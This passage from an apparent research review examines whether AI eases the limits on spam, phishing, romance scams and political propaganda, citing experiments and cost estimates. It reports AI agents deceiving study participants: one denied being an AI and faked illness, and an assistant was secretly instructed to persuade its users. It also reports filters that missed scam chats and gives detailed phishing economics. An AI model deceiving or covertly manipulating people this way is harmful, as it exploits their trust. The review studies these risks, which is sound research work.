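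The targets that thieves chose are better evidence, because they went where cashing out was easiest. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) compared PayPal, which processed $12 billion of payments in 2007, with four large American investment firms that together managed more than $4 trillion. The investment firms drew less than 1% of that year's phishing attacks, while PayPal was the target of 40% of phishing sites, even though it offered customers a stronger login than Fidelity, one of the four, did. Florêncio and Herley point out that PayPal exists to send money to strangers, while savings rarely leave an investment account.

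If the supply of money mules was what limited fraud, neither a small fall nor a rise in password theft would have changed the amount of fraud. More convincing phishing emails would have produced more stolen passwords that nobody could use. The researchers confine this conclusion to American consumers' bank accounts and do not claim that it holds for email accounts or other countries.

It also doesn't extend easily to scams in which victims send the money themselves. A wire transfer made in person is hard to reverse, and Regulation E does not cover it. A fraudster who persuades a victim to make one therefore doesn't need mules to make the payment hard to reverse, as password thieves do, although mules may still help to hide the trail. The fraudster does have to spend time on persuasion. No study from before generative AI measured such a scam from the inside, as Kanich and colleagues did with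 Storm, so the evidence that labour was the main constraint is mostly the scam compounds' use of forced workers.

### Why most people escaped

Close to two billion people used the internet around 2010, many of them with poor security, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that this is because a mass attack has to be profitable on average. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into their bank account, because some people use pets' names as passwords. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attacker could steal from the accounts this opened.

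*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* divides attacks into those whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, such as spam, and those that take effort for every person. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), a set of slides about that paper, compares the two using the Storm campaign, whose 350 million emails brought in about $2,800. An attacker who spent the same sum on an hour of minimum-wage work per target would reach 386 people. To make up for reaching so few, that attacker has to pick people who are visibly much richer than average, which protects everyone else.

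According to the slides, tailoring that multiplied the response to an email by 4.5 would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of sending it. Musser's lowest estimate for the computing cost of a machine-written post in 2023 was $0.0006, about 30 times as much. Tailoring pharmacy spam would not have been profitable at that price, but a scam that earned 30 times as much per email could have covered the cost.

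Here, labour per target does look like the limiting factor, which supports Brundage and colleagues' prediction about spear phishing. But this conclusion comes from a calculation, and nobody in these studies observed attackers deciding which targets to skip.

Attackers could hire people for routine work. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues used more than seven years of data from Freelancer.com to study jobs that helped customers abuse online services, and found that creating accounts was among the largest categories. Some of the labour behind online abuse therefore went into obtaining accounts to post from, which a text generator alone cannot supply.

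### Propaganda offices and their audiences

The Internet Research Agency's American work was part of a larger project that also aimed propaganda at Russians and at other countries. According to prosecutors, the larger project's monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles, or about $1.25 million, by September 2016. Even at the highest wage in Musser's model, the 80 or so staff of the translator project, working 160 hours a month each, would have cost about $122,000 a month, roughly a tenth of that budget. If the writing had been free, the backers would have saved at most about $1.5 million a year.

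The staff did get their posts in front of people. Facebook told the U.S. Congress in 2017 that it had found 470 of the agency's accounts, which had made about 80,000 posts that might have reached as many as 126 million people. That figure includes anyone whose feed may have shown a post, whether or not they read it.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), writing in *Nature Communications*, studied whether posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency affected American Twitter users. They surveyed nearly 1,500 users several times around the 2016 election and matched their answers to the posts each person could have seen from accounts they followed. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's accounts, and exposure was concentrated among people who strongly identified as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four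 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

A sample of that size cannot rule out a small effect, and a small effect can matter in a close election. The study also leaves out Facebook, Instagram and the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. But it suggests that the agency was not short of posts. Extra posts from the same accounts would have reached largely the same few people, most of whom leaned towards the candidate the agency favoured, and would have competed with a much larger volume of American political content.

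The Chinese government's domestic operation was far larger and had none of the agency's problems with language or access. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) draws on leaked emails from the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts that government workers wrote while posing as ordinary citizens. From these, the researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide. At the speeds in Musser's model, 5 to 25 posts an hour, that would take 9,000 to 45,000 full-time writers.

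Nearly all the people who wrote the Chinese government's fabricated social media posts were officials who did so alongside their normal jobs, so the government did not need to hire writers. They seldom argued with critics and mostly praised the country or changed the subject. They posted in bursts, at times when discontent might have turned into protest. About half of the posts appeared on government websites. King, Pan and Roberts estimated that about one in 178 posts on commercial sites was fabricated.

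The national total is an extrapolation from one district, so it could be well off. Even a much lower figure would show that a state with many employees can produce propaganda in bulk by hand. The timing of the bursts suggests that officials posted when they saw a need, and the leaked emails don't suggest that a labour shortage kept them from posting more. A language model would save these officials time, but it isn't clear that they would use that time to post more.

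### Whether language protected anyone

Foreign operators had trouble with language. In 2020 Graphika, a company that studies online networks, reported on Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that had posted at least 2,500 items in seven languages on more than 300 platforms over six years. The operators made mistakes typical of Russian speakers, which helped investigators connect the posts. Almost nobody engaged with the posts, but the operators also tended to abandon accounts after one use, so they were posting from accounts with no followers. Correct grammar would have made the operation harder to identify without giving it an audience.

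Operators with money could get around the language barrier by hiring fluent writers. In March 2020, Facebook removed a network that people in Ghana and Nigeria were running on behalf of individuals in Russia. The network targeted Americans, and English-speaking West Africans could write for that audience more naturally than staff in St Petersburg.

There is much less evidence that language protected whole countries. Storm's pharmacy spam gives a rough test, because it went to addresses all over the world and the examples that Kanich and colleagues quote are in English. If that had protected people who don't read English well, Americans should have responded more often than most. They had the lowest response rate of any country the team compared, while Bulgaria, India and Pakistan had some of the highest. Japan and Taiwan also had low rates, which would fit a language barrier. The researchers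 attributed most of the variation to the quality of spam filters and users' awareness of spam.

This test is weak, because an advertisement with a picture and a link contains little text. Poor Japanese or Finnish would hinder a scam that depends on weeks of conversation much more. Speakers of small languages may also have been safer because there are fewer of them. A gang that pays to translate its scripts and train its staff has to recover that cost from a smaller pool of victims, so it would start with English even if translation were fairly cheap. Separating these explanations would require fraud losses by language from before 2022, adjusted for income and for how easily money leaves the country's banks. None of the studies here has such figures. The idea that language barriers protected people is plausible for fraud by conversation, but it remains largely untested.

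### The limits by activity

| Activity | Already plentiful | What limited it | What the studies leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling goods by spam | Messages, web addresses, hosting | Getting past filters to willing buyers; later, for software, card payments | Whether better-written emails would have sold more |
| Emptying American bank accounts | Stolen passwords | Mules and banks' fraud checks | How many mules gangs had; other countries |
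| Scams by conversation | Possible victims | Probably labour | Cost per victim; how much language mattered |
| Attacks tailored to ordinary people | Possible victims | Labour per target | Whether attackers really reasoned this way |
| Russian propaganda in the United States | Posts and staff | Attention outside a small, partisan audience | Small effects; Facebook and Instagram |
| Chinese government posting at home | Writers, language and places to post | No shortage is visible | Whether the posts changed anyone's mind |

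None of these researchers varied the quality of the writing while keeping the audience the same. The spam and Twitter studies show that few people bought anything or changed their minds, but they don't show whether a better message or a patient conversation would have persuaded more of the same people.

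## Experiments on political persuasion by AI

Experiments can fill the gap that the Storm and Twitter studies left. Researchers recruit participants, usually through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assign each person to an AI's argument or to something else, then ask how much that person agrees with a political statement. The difference in agreement between the groups is the argument's effect.

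### From articles to conversations

*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and Grossman, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 8,221 Americans read either real articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns or articles by GPT-3 on the same themes. About 24% of people who had read no article on a theme agreed with its main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the real propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person edited the prompts and discarded the weaker articles, the remaining ones were at least as persuasive as the originals. A propagandist could therefore have replaced the writers with an editor, as in Musser's cost model, without losing persuasiveness. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the reading, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasted.

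Later experiments used chatbots instead of articles. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to persuade them. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, although people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

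A chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinion 41% more than a 200-word message that the same model wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the chat's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive. The gains below are in points on the 0–100 scale, on which the average conversation moved people by 9.4.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
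| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply from 12 or more drafts with a second model trained to predict changes of opinion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method on commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Fitting the replies to the person's views and background | 0.4 |

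The small gain from personalisation is surprising because tailoring was central to the forecasts of Brundage and colleagues. But they were thinking of phishing, where personal details make a false identity believable. In an argument about housing or taxes, facts about the issue matter more than facts about the reader.

The method of choosing among drafts matters more for covert operators. It raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Musser had calculated that monitoring by AI companies costs propagandists little if they can download a nearly equivalent model, and for persuasion they could, at least by the standards of 2024. But they would still need training data. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their predictor on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured the change in opinion.

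Gains in persuasion came with losses in accuracy. The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. About 81% of the 466,769 claims that the researchers checked were accurate, but when they told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gains in persuasion, since a large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. That much inaccuracy would embarrass a legitimate campaign but matter little to a propagandist.

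### Models against advertisements and experts

AI relieves a shortage of persuasive skill only if a model does at least as well as the persuaders an operator could otherwise use. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) assigned 5,198 Americans to a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a three-minute video of a teacher, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The chatbot did equally well whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people, three issues and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, a newer Claude model again did no better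 than the videos.

Models released later in 2025 did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people. On the tuition question, the models raised support by 20 points on average, against 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, they raised it by nearly 14 points against about 6, though the video figure came from the earlier trial because a technical fault had left viewers with a blank page. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the least. The instruction to use facts and evidence made both Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 points to 11, so a method that works on one model may fail on another. The models almost never refused the task, and in the second of the two experiments the researchers found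 only one conversation in which a model declined to argue its side. They did not measure how long the effects lasted.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during election campaigns. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opponents was around 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

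*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave AI the hardest test by comparing it with people who are unusually good at persuading. The experiment covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The researchers paid the human persuaders well, offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues. The effects below are differences, in points, from a chat about a neutral subject.

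| Persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally answered within a second, in about 294 words, while a debater needed a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI tied exactly with the coached debaters. Its lead over them therefore came from volume, which is closer to labour than to skill. But the tie also means that anyone with access to a leading model can have a persuader as good as a coached debating champion, at least in writing. Canvassers might do better in person, where they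 can use their voices and manner.

When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most action. In the contest with the canvassers, the AI also persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group gave, while the canvassers persuaded them to give about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.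 Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are small commitments, so these results don't show that a chatbot could change a vote.

### What it costs to get a voter to listen

All these studies skip the step of finding an audience, because the researchers pay people to read or to talk. Chen and colleagues put a price on that step in 2025. They divided the cost of getting one person to watch an advertisement or talk to a chatbot by the chance that this would change the person's mind:

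cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ lasting effect per person reached

For both chatbots and videos, Chen and colleagues started from the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks in their experiment. People watch advertisements less attentively at home than in a paid study, so they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which leaves 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand viewers, the price practitioners gave them for the 2024 campaign, each persuaded voter costs $100.

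To recruit people for the chatbot, they spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat about politics, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Offering a $1 payment made recruitment cheaper. Recruiting through Prolific was cheaper still, because its members already expect to be paid for their time.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
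| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through unpaid Meta invitations | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta invitations with payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The comparison favours the chatbot because Chen and colleagues reduced the video's effect to a hundredth and left the chatbot's unchanged. If they had used the experts' median answer of 14% instead, persuading a voter through YouTube would cost about $7. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost per persuaded voter to between $340 and $530. People who choose to chat probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to end, so the right reduction for the chatbot may be smaller. But the researchers noticed that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than people from Prolific. The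 estimate doesn't establish which method is cheaper.

Running the AI cost about 5 cents of the $3.68, and nearly all the rest went to paying for the person's attention, so a free model would lower the cost per voter by less than 2%. A more persuasive model would lower it more, because each conversation would have a larger effect. The immediate effect on the tuition question grew from 13 points in the 2025 trial to 20 in the 2026 trial. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the $74 would fall to about $48.

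Recruiting enough people is harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta invitation, 73 (0.9%) wrote two messages or more. If 130 million American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, the chatbot would win about 57,000 votes. Recruiting all of Prolific's 110,000 American users would win 5,500. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes even under the most pessimistic assumption. The Meta figure is probably too high, as Chen and colleagues say, because people respond more readily to a university than to other organisations. A covert operator would also have to keep its advertising accounts open.

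### A chatbot that argues when nobody asked

The owner of a popular chatbot would not need to buy an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much such an owner could change users' political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the normal assistant, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

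The eight-week covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign shifted it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues chose a subject that comes up easily because it touches on jobs, money and AI itself, but the assistant mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% of the targeted users had never encountered it. Questions about abortion, a more contested subject, made up 0.04% of conversations.

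But rarity explains only part of the result. Among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Some of that gap may be due to the effect fading over time, because it was larger among people whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to raise the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey. The assistant also wrote less about basic income in covert conversations, typically 54 words against 212 in the open one. Users who took part in more covert conversations did not change their minds more.

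Arguing harder would have been risky for the assistant's owner. Even with this restraint, the targeted users were more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using or recommend it, though their actual use did not fall. A more patient company, or one that trained the model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, might do better. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have put them on guard. But the researchers paid them to hold ten conversations a week, which created more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would.

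### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided using paid, forewarned participants by running their experiment without telling anyone. Their accounts posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion for others to argue against and can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the accounts' success rate was three to six times that of human commenters.

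The people whose views the researchers tried to change had not consented to an experiment, and the researchers let the model write as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and wrote that "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it had given the lead researcher a warning. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported that the university later promised an investigation and a review of how it assesses such research. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

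The deltas are evidence that machine-written arguments can persuade unpaid people who think they are reading a person, but they are weak evidence of how well a propaganda campaign would work. Everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked for counter-arguments and promised to consider them, so the AI accounts had a willing audience. Posters may also award a delta for a good point that doesn't change how they would act or vote. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI and human commenters, so the comparison with humans may partly reflect which posts the AI answered and how quickly. Some of the persuasion may also have come from the false biographies, which a human could have used too.

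### Cheap skill and scarce attention

An operator who already has people's attention gains most from these results. American campaigns tried AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported. The volunteers who reply to voters by text are usually not skilled debaters, and a model can now answer every reply at least as well as they can. Some voters start the conversation. Surveys cited in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that 8% to 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the question. Where people are already talking, skill and labour were plausibly the limit, and the experiments give good reason to think that AI has removed it. Effects that look small in a survey could then decide a close election.

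Most propagandists have to win people's attention first, and the experiments suggest they will have to do so repeatedly, because most of the effect is gone within months. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves noted in 2026 that, online, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its power to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, yet there is no sign that they are changing minds outside studies. This is only moderately strong evidence that they aren't, since successful covert persuasion would be hard to see and the best models are recent. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also accepts that the models persuade well but doubts that this will easily turn into influence.

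AI has eased the persuasion bottleneck, but for most propaganda the limit is probably still distribution, as earlier studies found. The main uncertainty is whether a model can also attract the attention that political persuasion needs, as the dating apps did by offering company. None of these trials tested that. The closest evidence is that fewer than one person in a hundred accepted the Meta invitation, which openly offered a conversation with a chatbot.

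## Experiments on AI-run phishing and romance scams

A persuasive model should be more useful for fraud than for politics, because a fraudster can make a living from a few victims. Researchers have tested this by having AI write phishing emails and hold the long conversations that romance scams involve. They could not take anyone's money, so they counted how many people clicked a link or installed an app.

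### Emails tailored by software

Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would take over the research and writing that made spear phishing slow. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for a person, usually reading two to five pages, then wrote a profile and an email based on it. The team recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

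In the control group, which got a lightly adapted spam email, 12% clicked the link. Emails by human experts and by the tool working alone each got 54%, and the tool with a person checking its work got 56%. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the people and described the wrong person in 4% of cases. The researchers needed about 34 minutes per person to do the same research and writing by hand for four people. The tool did it for about four cents.

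The trial tests labour and skill together, and the tool did well on both. The match with the experts is only approximate, since a click rate near 54% in groups of about 25 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, inviting them to join a research project, while the tool wrote a separate email for each person. One good email was enough because the recipients were all students or university staff. A single email would do much worse on a mixed list of strangers, where the tool should have its greatest advantage.

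### From a click to money

Heiding and colleagues went on to estimate what each method would earn. They used this formula for the expected revenue from one email:

revenue = money taken from a victim × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money

They set the money taken at $136, an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for the last term, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate online shops buy something, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. At the median rate, and after subtracting the average Russian wage as the value of the fraudster's time, the experts lost about $2 an hour and the automated tool earned about $95 an hour. Building the tool would cost roughly $16,000 in an engineer's time, which a fraudster would recover after about 10,000 emails.

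The estimate depends heavily on two assumptions. It assumes the experts spend half an hour on each recipient, although in the trial the whole group got the same email. If that half hour were spread over 25 people, the same formula would give the experts about $81 an hour, close to the tool's $95. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. If a person had to spend ten minutes on everyone who clicked, the tool's profit would fall from $95 an hour to about $10. In Herley's account of the Nigerian letters, most of the scammer's work comes after somebody responds, and the 2024 trial stops at that point.

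### Older volunteers and university staff

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 members of two seniors' organisations in California who had agreed to join a study about emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link in at least one email. The emails were much simpler than the tailored ones of 2024, and one offered free coffee at a charity event.

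The trial shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI made phishing more effective. No one lost money in the trial. One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently come close to losing money in a real scam. The fraudster had won his trust, but his bank declined the payment.

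*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run as part of a German university's phishing training. The researchers started with only the email addresses of 7,741 staff and found public information about 4,010 of them. Open models turned that information into profiles and emails for about three cents each. The models ran on the researchers' own machines, so an attacker using this method would leave no trace with an AI company.

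| Email | Sent to | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, from a human-written template | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a phishing researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate. That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, who may differ in other ways. Among the several hundred staff who had public information and got a generic email, about 6% clicked. Personalisation raised clicks by about two thirds over that rate. The AI-written generic email did no better than the old template, so fluent writing alone did not raise clicks in an office where people already wrote fluent emails.

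The researcher who wrote the last hundred emails by hand had the same kind of web pages as the models and only seven minutes per person, but got more than twice as many clicks. Here AI replaced the labour but not all of the skill. This may be due more to the models used than to the limits of AI in general, since Czybik and colleagues used modest open models and deliberately did little to tune the attack, while the 2024 tool relied on a leading commercial model. For most fraudsters, cost matters more than this gap in skill. At the Russian wage in Heiding and colleagues' estimate, seven minutes of work costs about 64 cents, or $2.60 per click, compared with about 30 cents per click for the AI. A fraudster with a few rich targets would still do better writing to them personally, but one with thousands of ordinary targets would do better using the model.

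More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. Staff with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others. Those staff may be warier, but the models also used slightly less of a long profile when writing the emails.

A week before the phishing emails started, the university sent all recipients a briefing about the training that linked to material on spotting phishing, which probably lowered all the rates. It also told its spam filter to let the emails through, which would have raised them. Similarly, when email programs blocked the 2024 team's first choice of control email, the team rewrote it until they accepted it. Leaving filters out is a serious omission, because the Storm campaign lost nearly all its messages before anyone could read them. Heiding and Lermen argue that emails with unique wording will slip past filters that look for known text,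 which is plausible, but none of these trials tested it. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the 2026 team work, advises organisations to assume that some accounts will fall to personalised phishing and to limit what an intruder can do with them.

### How much of a romance scam is scripted chat

Phishing needs only a moment of misplaced trust, but the scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia need weeks of it. A worker befriends or courts someone by text, and the gang then steers that person towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most were trafficking survivors who had done the texting, and 30 had held higher positions, including as managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

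The researchers divide the scam into a first contact, a long period of building trust, and the extraction of money. They mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans that former workers drew and staffing data that personnel managers confirmed. There, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, largely by following scripts. Once a victim trusted a worker, the worker had to hand the victim over to senior staff.

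The 87% is a share of one division's headcount, not of hours or money across the industry. Taken at face value, it means that a model able to do all the scripted chat would cut the division from 300 people to about 39. Its costs would fall by a smaller percentage, since senior staff presumably cost more to keep and the gang also has to buy accounts, at $70 to $100 for a profile with identity documents. If the gang instead used the model to court ten times as many people, the 39 would become the constraint, because they would have to extract money from ten times as many victims and launder the proceeds.

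AI had already taken over part of the work. In the 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider mentioned using ChatGPT daily to translate messages, polish them or draft replies from the chat history. One worker said, "I do not speak a single word English". Language is no longer much of a barrier for these gangs, at least in text. But no insider described a scam run entirely by software. They said this was because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying AI companies to use their models.

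*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) compared the cost of AI romance scams, run in a synthetic online environment, with that of human labour in scam centres. Moderately sized open models cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%. Very small models could not run the scam on their own, and the safety features of the leading commercial models held up. Because this was a simulation, the result is evidence about labour costs but not about how real victims would respond. A gang that has already bought and confined its workers has less reason to use AI than a newcomer without a compound, so the saving may bring in new operators before it empties the compounds.

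Safety features can also miss scams that look like ordinary conversation. Gressel and colleagues wrote 250 synthetic romance-scam conversations, covering only the friendly early stages, and ran them through three companies' content filters. The filters correctly identified none of them, although one of the three caught nearly all of a set of tax scams. The filters judged messages one at a time, and each romance message looked harmless by itself, but an AI company can also look at how an account behaves over weeks.

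### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether software could do the trust-building stage. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its contacts, and 22 completed the study. The volunteers believed the research was about how people form relationships online and that they would text two people on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in methods from scammers' playbooks. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

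The agent broke its messages into short bursts, added typos and delays, went offline at night and restarted the conversation after long silences. It denied being an AI when volunteers asked. It was instructed to pretend to fall ill on the fourth day, to win sympathy, and to mention an app on the fifth. On the seventh day both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Afterwards the volunteers rated each partner on several established scales. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if people really trusted the two partners equally.

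| Scale | What it asks, in short | p-value for the AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Could you confide in this person? | 0.004 |
| Connection | Did the chats make you feel less lonely? | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Would this person keep a promise? | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Were you comfortable sharing personal details? | 0.085 |
| Average of all four | | 0.007 |

Ten of the 22 volunteers (about 46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. The researchers call the difference significant but report no test of it. The probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large depends on how many volunteers installed both apps. It is about 3% if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% if nobody installed both. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some of the gap may reflect which app people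 wanted.

The blinding is also questionable. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and several volunteers did say that a passing suspicion had faded. But some may have guessed earlier, and people who think they are talking to a research team's friendly chatbot have little reason to be wary of it.

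Even with these doubts, the result is evidence against the idea that trust is a bottleneck AI can't ease. Squire's guarded buyers and the dating studio's paid video callers both suggested that people hold back some trust until they have proof they are dealing with a human. The volunteers in this study got no such proof and still confided more in the software, probably because it was never busy or bored. They described it as a good listener and sent it most of their messages. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed champion debaters in political argument because it wrote more and faster. In both cases, cheap labour produced what looks like a gain in skill or trust.

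It could do the same in a real scam, where one worker handles dozens of conversations at once and can't give anyone full attention. But the human partners in the experiment were amateurs. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and are desperate because they are under threat.

The volunteers had also agreed in advance to talk to both partners, who introduced themselves as members of the study team. A stranger who opens with a "wrong number" text doesn't have a university's backing, and most people never reply. The experiment didn't test finding victims or getting past a platform's defences, and it provides little evidence about whether software could keep a deception going for months.

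### Voices as proof

People who doubt a new friend often ask for a call. Most of the insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their gangs routinely used face- or voice-swapping software to get through brief video calls. One team of men posing as soldiers shared a laptop that changed their faces on video, so several of them could play the same persona.

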